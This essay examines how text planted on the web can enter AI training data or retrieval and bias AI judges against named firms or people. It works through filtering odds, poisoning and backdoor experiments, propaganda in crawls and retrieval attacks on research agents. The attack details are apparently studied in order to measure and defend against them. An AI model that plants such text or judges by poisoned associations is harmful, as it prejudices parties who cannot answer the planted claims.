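# Planting Web Content to Bias Future AI Judges

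## How web text can become a judge's prior opinion

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text, most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Companies and institutions now use such models to assess job applicants, recommend products and draft decisions in legal disputes. A model used this way is an AI judge. Seeding means publishing text on the open web so that it enters the training data of later models and shifts how they judge a named person, firm or product. The text may be true, slanted or invented.

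The worry is older than most present uses of AI judges. An early blog post, vgel.me's *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, pointed out that a public post may be enough to plant something in a company's training data, without breaking into the company. That is true of getting text into the training data, but several more steps lie between a web page and a verdict, and most of them discard or dilute text.

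### From a web page to a verdict

Suppose a building firm expects a payment dispute with a roofing contractor and publishes an article claiming that the contractor habitually abandons jobs. The article cannot influence a model until a crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, reaches the site. Common Crawl, an organisation that gives its copies away and supplies much of the text used to train models, put 2.16 billion pages into its October 2026 crawl. A new page has a fair chance of being included. According to Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl included 626 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, about 30% of the total. The organisation encourages businesses to get their content into training data, which it compares in importance to search rankings, and a firm can plant lies about a rival by the same route.

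Commercial developers publish little about what they do with crawled pages. The fullest account is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents each stage of an open project at the Allen Institute for AI to build a family of models. The project's software first extracts each page's text and discards the code, along with much of what would help a human reader assess the site, such as its layout. Filters then remove pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, contain common spam phrases, or are not in English. The next step, deduplication, removes copies. If the building firm had put the identical article on a thousand sites, the aim would be to keep only one.

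| Stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After deduplication | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one crawled document in eighty ends up in the training mix. An original article in ordinary English has better odds, since most of the discarded documents are junk, foreign-language pages or duplicates. Of the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication, roughly a third went into the mix. The developers chose them by topic and by a quality score, which a small classifier assigned by comparing the text with samples of good and ordinary writing. They left out low-scoring text and repeated the best text up to seven times. None of these steps checked whether a claim about a roofing contractor was true.

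The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The article leaves at most a slight change in the weights, making words such as "abandoned" a little more probable after the contractor's name. The model does not store the article as a record labeled with its author and date.

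The size of the effect depends partly on the poison rate, the share of training text that somebody planted. Pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A thousand-word article is perhaps 1,300 tokens, or about one part in 4.5 billion. In a corpus of that size, a poison rate of 0.001% would require 59 million planted tokens, or about 45,000 such articles.

Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material. Over a fifth of this was web text from the higher quality bands, so a well-written article could appear in training again. The material also included multiple-choice questions that the developers had another model create from discussions in academic sections of the forum Reddit.

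Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant or judge. Olmo 3's post-training had three parts. The model learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and then practised on tasks with rewards for good results. Many of these were tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The contractor probably appears nowhere in this material, so post-training would neither repeat the accusation nor correct it. Only experiments can show how so much unrelated training affects a faint association.

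Finally, the dispute arises, perhaps years after the article appeared. Somebody gives the model the record (the evidence and arguments properly put before a judge in a case) and asks for a decision. The record names the contractor but doesn't include the article. The model still processes that name with weights that the article helped to set.

### Training and retrieval

The same article could reach an AI judge much more directly through retrieval, which many systems use. When a question comes in, software fetches web pages or other documents and places them next to the question in the model's input, without changing the model itself.

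With retrieval, an article can have an effect as soon as a search finds it, and the effect ends when the search stops finding it. The operator can log which pages the system fetched, and a party who sees the log can respond to them. Training is slower and harder to undo. The web text used to train Olmo 3 stopped at the end of 2024, so an article from January 2025 came too late for the model, even though its developers did not describe it until December 2025. Once an article has affected a model's weights, deleting it from the web does not change the model, and no log connects the article to a verdict. Outside researchers can search the training data of a fully open model, but not that of most commercial models.

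Retrieval may also be the stronger influence for little-known names. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of language models' brand preferences, cites earlier work in which retrieval affected small brands more than the models' existing opinions did. Evidence that a web page changed an assistant's answer is therefore evidence of seeding only if the researchers switched retrieval off or trained the model themselves.

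The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes a tool that works from defined collections of documents and uses retrieval to keep its legal reasoning accurate. Such a restriction keeps stray web articles out of the tool's input, but it does not remove what the underlying language model absorbed in pretraining.

### What AI judges decide today

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is the clearest current example of AI helping to decide disputes. The association, a large American provider of private dispute resolution, launched the tool in November 2025 for construction cases only (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Its *AI Arbitrator* page now offers it for commercial cases too. Cases must have two parties and rest on documents without live testimony, and both sides must agree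 to use the tool. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and issues the award. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, one legal scholar doubted that American courts would enforce an award if no human had signed off on it.

The AI Arbitrator does not decide cases, so a learned opinion about a party could affect the outcome only through its draft award. The parties may check the AI's summaries of their case, but they see neither its analysis of the key issues nor the draft. If the contractor's reputation biased the analysis, only the human arbitrator could notice.

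As of March 2026, the tool had not produced its first award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The association also runs a Resolution Simulator, which its June 2026 post, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, distinguishes from the arbitrator. A single party uses the simulator to get a non-binding mock decision for planning or settlement talks. A contractor who receives an unfavorable forecast may well settle for less.

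LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant uses language models to search for candidates and assess applicants against a recruiter's requirements. The recruiter still chooses whom to contact. Unlike a large company, most applicants have very little written about them on the web. Planted text about such a person would have few other accounts to compete with, but it would also be very rare in the training data.

AI judges work with the least supervision when they recommend products, since a shopper can just ask an assistant what to buy. The audits cited in *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that assistants favor well-known brands when two products have identical specifications. They also found that different wordings of the same shopping request produce lists with few recommendations in common. Anyone measuring a preference for a brand therefore has to average over many wordings to avoid mistaking chance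 variation for bias.

Large language models (LLMs) also judge other models' answers, both in benchmarks and in training, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge scores a single answer or chooses between two. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) catalogued twelve biases in such judges and tested six models for them. To test for one bias, they compared verdicts on answers attributed to a well-known model with verdicts on those attributed to an anonymous alias. For another, they attached an invented book citation to an answer to see whether the appearance of authority would sway the judge.

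### Two judges, one record

Ye and colleagues keep the judge fixed in their tests and change what it is shown. Seeding instead changes the judge, through the text in its training data. Its effect is the difference between the verdicts two AI judges reach on the same record when only their training data differs.

Probability theory gives a simple way to state how much an earlier opinion should matter. Express each side's chances as odds, so that a probability of 60% becomes odds of 3 to 2. The prior odds are the judge's odds before seeing the record. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence: it is the probability of finding this evidence if the party is in the right, divided by the probability of finding it if the party is in the wrong. The posterior odds, after the judge has seen the record, are the product of the two. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

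log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Suppose the record weakly favours the contractor, by 1.5 to 1. A neutral judge, starting at even odds, ends at 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability that the contractor is right. If seeding has lowered another judge's prior odds for the contractor to 2 to 3, multiplying by 1.5 gives 1 to 1, or 50%. The neutral judge finds for the contractor, but the seeded judge has a tie, which the contractor loses if it carries the burden of proof.

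When the evidence favors the contractor by 20 to 1, the same two judges reach probabilities of about 95% and 93%. The seeded opinion lowers the log odds by the same amount as before, but the gap in probability shrinks from ten points to two, and both judges find for the contractor.

When the rule is to favour whichever side is more likely to be right, a neutral judge needs evidence better than 1 to 1 and the seeded judge needs evidence better than 1.5 to 1. The two judges reach different decisions only when the evidence falls between those values. The harm a given prejudice does therefore depends on how many cases are close, and rankings of similar products or applicants may consist largely of close cases. A stricter rule changes the range of evidence over which the judges disagree. If a system acted only on probabilities of at least 95%, evidence of 20 to 1 would be enough for the neutral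 judge but not quite enough for the seeded one.

This calculation assumes that the judge's earlier opinion doesn't affect how it reads the evidence, but it may. A judge who already thinks the contractor is unreliable may read an ambiguous delay on site as another abandoned job, and so treat evidence worth 1.5 to 1 as if it were worth 1.2 to 1. The seeded judge's probability then drops from 50% to about 44%. Misreading can also weaken the protection that strong evidence offers against the earlier opinion. On the other hand, the calculation may overstate the earlier opinion's effect, because language models don't perform it, and a model instructed to decide on the record might give its earlier opinion less weight than the formula does.

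In most situations it would be foolish to ignore what one already knows about a contractor, so a prior opinion is not a fault in itself. But a judge must decide from the record alone because each side can respond to what is in it, and a contractor cannot respond to an article it has never heard of.

Researchers can create the two judges deliberately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) trains models on web text containing controlled amounts of planted text that favours one of two competing entities, and keeps planted text out of post-training. It then compares the probability each model gives to a statement favouring the promoted entity with the probability it gives to the same statement with the names exchanged. This measures the prior odds in the formula. Because the test involves no record, it cannot show by itself how often a verdict would change.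 A swap test, which judges the same case again with the parties' names exchanged or replaced, can show how much the names affect the verdict.

### The parallel with juries

Courts have long faced the problem of jurors who arrive with an opinion formed from media coverage of the case, known as pretrial publicity. In voir dire, the court or the lawyers question potential jurors to find and remove biased ones. A continuance postpones the trial in the hope that the publicity will fade. A change of venue moves the trial to a place where jurors have seen less of the coverage. A curative instruction tells jurors to disregard something they have already learned, and a prompt can give a model the same instruction.

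Opinions on seeding fall into roughly three groups. Some people think it works. They argue that anyone can publish on the web, that filters target spam rather than falsehood, and that experiments with planted text have shifted models' preferences. In a small early demonstration by vgel.me, 100 copies of a planted example, 0.2% of a set of training conversations, led a small model called GPT-2 to recommend a fictional hacking app, even to a user who wanted a flight to New York. But those copies went straight into the post-training data, where each example has far more influence than one web page among billions, so the result provides little evidence about whether seeding the web works.

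Others hold that seeding mostly fails because planted text makes up too little of the training data to matter, later training removes much of whatever effect remains, and a decent record outweighs the rest. On this view, an interested party would do better to target retrieval, which is faster and does not require guessing what some future developer will collect.

A third position compares AI judges to human jurors. Decades of psychological research have found that jurors who read damaging coverage of a case before trial are more likely to reach a guilty verdict. If AI judges resemble jurors, those studies can be used to predict how a prior opinion will affect their verdicts and which remedies will work poorly. The resemblance is open to dispute, since a juror remembers reading the news and can be asked about it, while a model may give no reliable account of where an association came from.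 A model's bias may also affect far more cases, because a juror decides one case with eleven others, while the same trained model may judge thousands.

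## The case that planted text can reach future judges

The building firm that expects a dispute with its roofing contractor needs only a website, not access to a developer's systems. It also doesn't need to know which model will assess the dispute, because developers draw on many of the same sources. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the collection used to train Olmo 3, and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM, two other large open collections of training text. An article that gets into the crawl could therefore end up in the training data of many future judges.

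The web contains little about a local roofer or most job applicants. A few hostile articles would be a tiny share of a model's training data about Boeing, but they could be most of its data about the roofer. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put the journalist first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the article's title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page rather than being trained on it, since developers don't retrain their models overnight. But the example does show that a single page can shape chatbots' answers when nobody else has written about the subject.

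The attacker also benefits from publishing before a dispute begins, when the contractor has little reason to look for hostile articles and no opposing lawyer is checking what the building firm publishes. If the contractor later finds the accusation and answers it, the answer can reach only models trained after it is published.

Post-training may cancel the effect of planted text. *Writing For The AIs*, an Astral Codex Ten post about writing to shape what future models believe, predicts that a good argument for atheism will have little effect, because religion is so sensitive that companies will train their models to be neutral about it regardless of what the web text contains. That may well be right about religion, but companies can do this only for subjects they have thought about, and they have not thought about a local roofing contractor.

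So an attacker has an opportunity. Researchers have partly answered both whether planted text gets through the filters and whether enough of it gets through to matter.

### Getting text into the data

Early research on poisoned training data mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the data, and hundreds of papers studied the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could alter training data. Many large image collections of the time were lists of web addresses, and each developer who used one downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the addresses had lapsed and were for sale, so a buyer could have substituted other pictures. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. The second way was through Wikipedia.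 Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that copy permanently.

The team notified Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets it had studied. The maintainers of six datasets adopted a check that exposes substituted files. At the time, the team knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

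Both methods depend on sources that an attacker can identify in advance. Most pretraining text comes from a general crawl, and nobody outside the developer can tell which of its pages will survive filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the odds of survival for public comments, which outsiders can add to other people's pages. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl for comment sections. Working only with archived copies of pages, not live sites, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the altered pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3.

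Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still carried one passed the filters. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends with planted text in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

That is about one page in 750. For example, an attacker might aim for 250 planted documents, the number that was enough to change a model's behaviour in an experiment described below.

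| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages chosen at random | – | 186,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| Page survives filtering | 5.5% | 250 |

An attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages but would post only about 6,300 comments, because most of the pages have nowhere to comment. The researchers think an attacker could automate this.

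The filters work on whole pages, and a short comment seems to make little difference to the outcome. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their natural comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. One comment that passed the quality filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, but this did not significantly improve survival.

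The estimate is probably too high for a real campaign. In a larger sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need around 820,000 attempts to reach 250 documents. Moderators and anti-bot software would stop more attempts, but the researchers could not measure how many without spamming real sites. The estimate is also based on the filters of a single open project, and a commercial developer's may be stricter. However, a firm that publishes on its own website doesn't need to find pages that accept comments, which is the step where the most attempts fail.

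Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. The researchers tested this step on several kinds of planted text. Strings of random characters, which some attacks rely on, survived in 1.2% of documents. Plain claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3%. This adds to the concern about AI judges, because a smear of the contractor is the kind of fluent, ordinary claim that a good paraphrase preserves.

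Advertisements were not a viable way to plant text. In 330,567 archived pages, the researchers found more than a million advertising slots but no text advertisements. Most slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but the advertisements sat in separate frames whose text the crawler did not collect. The little text it did collect contained nothing an advertiser had written.

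### What has already got in

The comment study is a simulation. State propaganda is the best place to look for evidence that interested parties' text has actually entered models, because it is plentiful and has identifiable publishers. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for such propaganda and reported the results in April 2026.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* is mainly about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly meant to influence language models. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 of the network's English pages, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

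DFRLab tested whether such text had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no post-training. The researchers gave the model an article's opening sentence and checked whether it continued with the rest. Most Pravda pages are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023, so they used a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word. Few outlets outside Russia had written about the subject, and DFRLab thinks this makes such an article more influential once a model has been trained on it.

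Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab tried. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, had built its sites so that articles appear only when a browser runs the page's code, and the archived pages DFRLab checked contained no article text. The ordinary press releases on Glassbridge sites were readable, however. The model reproduced one nearly verbatim, an announcement of a documentary by a Chinese state broadcaster, and it also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from others. These press releases may be more relevant to a commercial dispute than the propaganda, because the details of an obscure firm had passed from a press release into a very large model. A press release often appears on many sites at once, though, which probably helped.

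DFRLab acknowledges the limits of the test. The model is about two generations behind the leading systems, and Meta does its own filtering, so a page in Common Crawl may not have been in the training data. The null results also don't show that the model learned nothing from the articles, because a model can learn from an article without being able to recite it. But even when a model can recite an article, that doesn't show that it treats the article's claims as true, let alone that it would judge a party by them. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda's pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers about Russian foreign policy goes well beyond what it measured.

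A publisher's influence also depends on which other publishers are in the dataset. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified pages from state-owned and state-influenced media in FineWeb. These made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Among them, the share from outlets under government editorial control, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, probably because publishers blocked the crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The exact figures depend on how one classifies outlets whose independence has changed. With classifications from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

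The result suggests that a hostile account can gain influence when better sources withdraw, even if its publisher writes nothing more. This matters most where there was little text to begin with. State media supply 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur pages, and over half of those come from controlled outlets. A small firm is in a similar position, since a few publishers may have produced most of the text about it.

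Li and colleagues also point out that FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Their collection contains 118 million articles, of which 58 million are distinct. A page that stays online may therefore enter the training data several times, even if nobody copies it.

The most direct evidence that published text changes a model's opinions comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted with CulturaX, an open training collection. They found that 3.1 million CulturaX documents, 1.64% of the Chinese portion, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news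 sites, so most of the text had spread to other sites. Commercial models were evidently trained on this material too. When given the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of it, they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases.

The team then continued pretraining an open model, Llama 2 13B, on scripted news articles, gave it ordinary post-training in English, and asked it about Chinese politics in Chinese. After only 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text.

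This is better evidence for the threat than any recitation test, because ordinary prose shifted how a model evaluated someone, and post-training did not remove the shift. But the conditions favored the effect, since the articles were concentrated at the end of pretraining, in a model that had been trained on little Chinese text. A government that scripts the press can also produce far more text than a building firm. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been an unintended by-product of propaganda aimed at people.

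Claude Opus 4, a leading commercial model, also picked up public text by accident. Anthropic researchers had published transcripts of an experiment in which a Claude model was given a fictional account of its own training, involving a chicken producer called Jones Foods. Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 of these transcripts. In its report on the model, Anthropic says an early version sometimes treated the fiction as fact. It referred to Jones Foods, and in one exchange it reasoned about the company's interests before answering "How are you?". This happened mostly when a prompt used the transcripts' distinctive format or asked about animal welfare. Targeted training largely but not completely removed the behaviour.

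So a developer with every reason to be careful had let misleading text into its own model's training data. There was a huge amount of it, and its format resembled one that Anthropic uses later in training, which probably strengthened the effect. Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggested that the text was very unlikely to have influenced the model's behaviour more widely. But Anthropic could trace the problem because it recognised its own characters. An employee who saw Claude criticise a roofing contractor would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

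### How much is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested whether an attacker has to poison a certain share of a model's training data, as most researchers assumed until recently. If so, models become harder to poison as their training sets grow. In the largest pretraining experiment of its kind, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text.

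Each planted document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger (a fixed string that does not occur in normal text), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

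The number of planted examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the team planted the examples in post-training, and the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

It is tempting to read this as a recipe for prejudice, with the contractor's name as the trigger. A judge with such a backdoor would behave normally in every test that left the name out. But there is an important difference between a trigger and a name. The trigger appears only in planted documents, so however much clean text the developers add, everything the model learns about it comes from the attacker. A real party has other text to compete with. If *n* planted documents and *m* other documents mention the party, the planted share of what the model reads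 about it is

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

For an invented trigger, *m* is zero, so planted documents make up 100% of those that mention it, however large the collection. If 30 other documents mention a contractor, 250 planted ones make up 89% of the total. If a million mention a manufacturer, the same 250 make up 0.025%, and *m* keeps growing as developers collect more text. A constant number of planted documents might therefore be enough against an obscure firm, but there is much less reason to expect it to work against a famous one.

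Even in the obscure firm's case, the experiment tested something much simpler than reaching a verdict. Producing gibberish after a fixed string is about as simple a lesson as a model can learn. To harm the contractor, a judge would have to apply claims about abandoned jobs to a new dispute described in different words. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and that earlier work had found some complex behaviours harder to plant. The gibberish test also took place before any post-training. In the German test, further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

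The figure of 250 also doesn't apply directly to comments. The planted documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If 250 comments survived the filters, they would supply roughly 3% of the planted text that Souly and colleagues used. The comment study's training experiment also used far more text than that, as the smallest dose for its largest model works out to about 520,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 surviving comments would change how a model evaluates anyone.

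It is also unclear how a model's opinion changes as the amount of planted text increases. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of several models on text that contained false answers to factual questions. The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then switched abruptly to the false answer. Some facts were easier to displace than others under the same exposure. When all of the added text was poisoned, a shift became visible after about 100,000 tokens, but no web campaign could achieve that concentration. Still, if opinions about a firm change in the same way, a campaign that had no visible effect on one model might succeed against the next with only a little more text.

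Larger models may not be safer, either. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure. The study used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, so it is only weak evidence about text on the open web.

Estimates of the cost of seeding are correspondingly rough. For a contest in back-of-the-envelope calculation, Marcellino (2025) estimated the cost of biasing the kind of AI judge that would score the entry. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the contest, according to the announcement, *$300 Fermi Model Competition*.) Marcellino assumed that a future model would train on 10 trillion tokens and that a phrase would have to appear in 0.01% to 1% of them for the model to favour entries containing it. That is 1 billion to 100 billion tokens, which would cost $1,000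 to $100,000 at $1 per million tokens of machine-written text.

The estimated cost depends almost entirely on the assumed percentage, which Marcellino got by asking ChatGPT and slightly refining its answer. If a constant number of documents is enough, the cost is far lower. At the same price per token, the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment would cost 42 cents. Both sums cover only writing the text, so neither is the full cost of biasing a judge. Marcellino assumed that the text would go straight into the training set, and Souly and colleagues put theirs there themselves. In Anthropic's view, attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into a developer's data, rather than by the number of examples they could insert.

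## The case that seeding training data is a poor attack

If the building firm publishes its hostile article today, years may pass before a model trained on it assesses the dispute, and the parties may have settled by then. The firm also can't find out whether the article had any effect until a new model comes out, so it can't adjust its approach before then.

The attack is also unlikely to succeed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, an attempt to plant a comment on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, and ordinary post-training weakened the preferences that planted text had created. An article that does reach the training data competes with whatever else the web contains about the contractor.

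Developers can also filter their training data again for each new model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one team's attempt to keep Russian state propaganda out of a model's training data. The team excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, and filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. A developer that knew about a smear campaign could exclude its pages in the same way. But the team knew of no earlier model whose developers had done such filtering, and anyone is unlikely to compile a blocklist for something as small as a roofing dispute.

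A page written to be retrieved avoids most of these problems. Its author doesn't have to wait for a new model and can test the page by asking a chatbot a question. If seeding is slow, unreliable and hard to test, a firm that wants to influence an AI judge should spend its money on search results instead.

### How well retrieval attacks work

A blogger named Stoner argues that seeding training data is a poor attack and tried a quicker one. Stoner spent about $12 and twenty minutes putting up a website that announced Stoner's victory in the world championship of 6 Nimmt!, a card game that has no world championship, and adding a paragraph that cited the site to the game's Wikipedia article. Several leading chatbots then named Stoner as the champion. As with the hot-dog ranking, nobody else had written about the subject. The test used one question and a few chatbots, so it doesn't give a success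 rate.

The best source on success rates is *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell study of programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. User-written pages, mostly on Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The same few pages kept turning up for differently worded questions.

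For each agent and topic, the team picked the user-written page that came up most often and added to its search snippet about 13 words promoting an invented business. They altered the results before the agent received them and posted nothing on the live web.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invented business, if so | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
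| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

When the search didn't return the altered page, no report named the business. In a harder version of the test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved. When the search returned an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the reports still named the business. The agents were warier of some claims than others, and recommended an invented roadside assistance company far more readily than an invented cryptocurrency.

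These rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.13% chance of getting into the training data, and getting in may not change anything. The comparison is uneven because the Cornell team chose pages it had already seen the agents retrieve. But being able to do that is a real advantage of the retrieval route, since an outside attacker can see which pages a search returns but not which pages survive a developer's filters.

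The results may not carry over to commercial systems. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The team could not alter what commercial agents retrieve without posting false text publicly, so it could only count their citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure varies widely between products. The study also did not test whether moderators would delete planted comments before a search engine found them. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a Reddit spokesperson said the company has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years.

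However, after a draft of the study appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting this manipulation there. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through one agent, again with simulated results, and 10% of its reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

The idea predates these agents. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues showed that text on a web page could bias a language model towards products the page's author wanted to promote, which they called preference manipulation. The Cornell team points out that this earlier work didn't establish which pages real systems retrieve or whether an outsider could alter them.

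### The argument over Pravda

The most widely cited evidence that planted text sways chatbots is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025), reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The press took this as proof that training data was the problem, as in Meduza's headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

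Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5% and found little evidence that Russia had succeeded in "grooming" the models. The two audits differ in almost every part of their design.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each put 32 times |
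| Wording | Neutral, leading or meant to elicit falsehoods | Neutral, asking for yes or no and a list of sources |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

Wording probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise that Ukraine's president had banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a bad actor trying to produce misinformation, and some of these included instructions meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards. Those prompts are a fair test of whether a chatbot can be misused, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

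Scoring explains some of the rest. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped false claims with claims the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. This objection overstates the problem, because under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunking. The team's complaint that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts is stronger, since nobody can check how much the wording mattered.

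The two audits' findings differ mainly on how the chatbots handled false claims. Their figures for how often answers linked to Pravda's pages are much closer, at 12% and 8%.

### Thin coverage as an explanation

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. When somebody asks a chatbot about such a subject, its search returns whatever exists, which may be propaganda. The chatbot cites it because there is nothing better, whether or not anyone meant to influence a model.

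The pattern of links fits this account fairly well. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and no chatbot cited Pravda in answering them. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to five narrower questions. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, cited the network all eight times when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, but never when asked the same question about Ukraine. Obscurity alone wasn't enough, though, since several equally narrow questions produced no Pravda links.

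The account explains the links to Pravda better than it explains the false answers. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, but it never linked to Pravda. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or guessed yes. Overall, the team thinks the chatbots are unlikely to have made up their false answers, partly because several made the same errors, but it did not test this.

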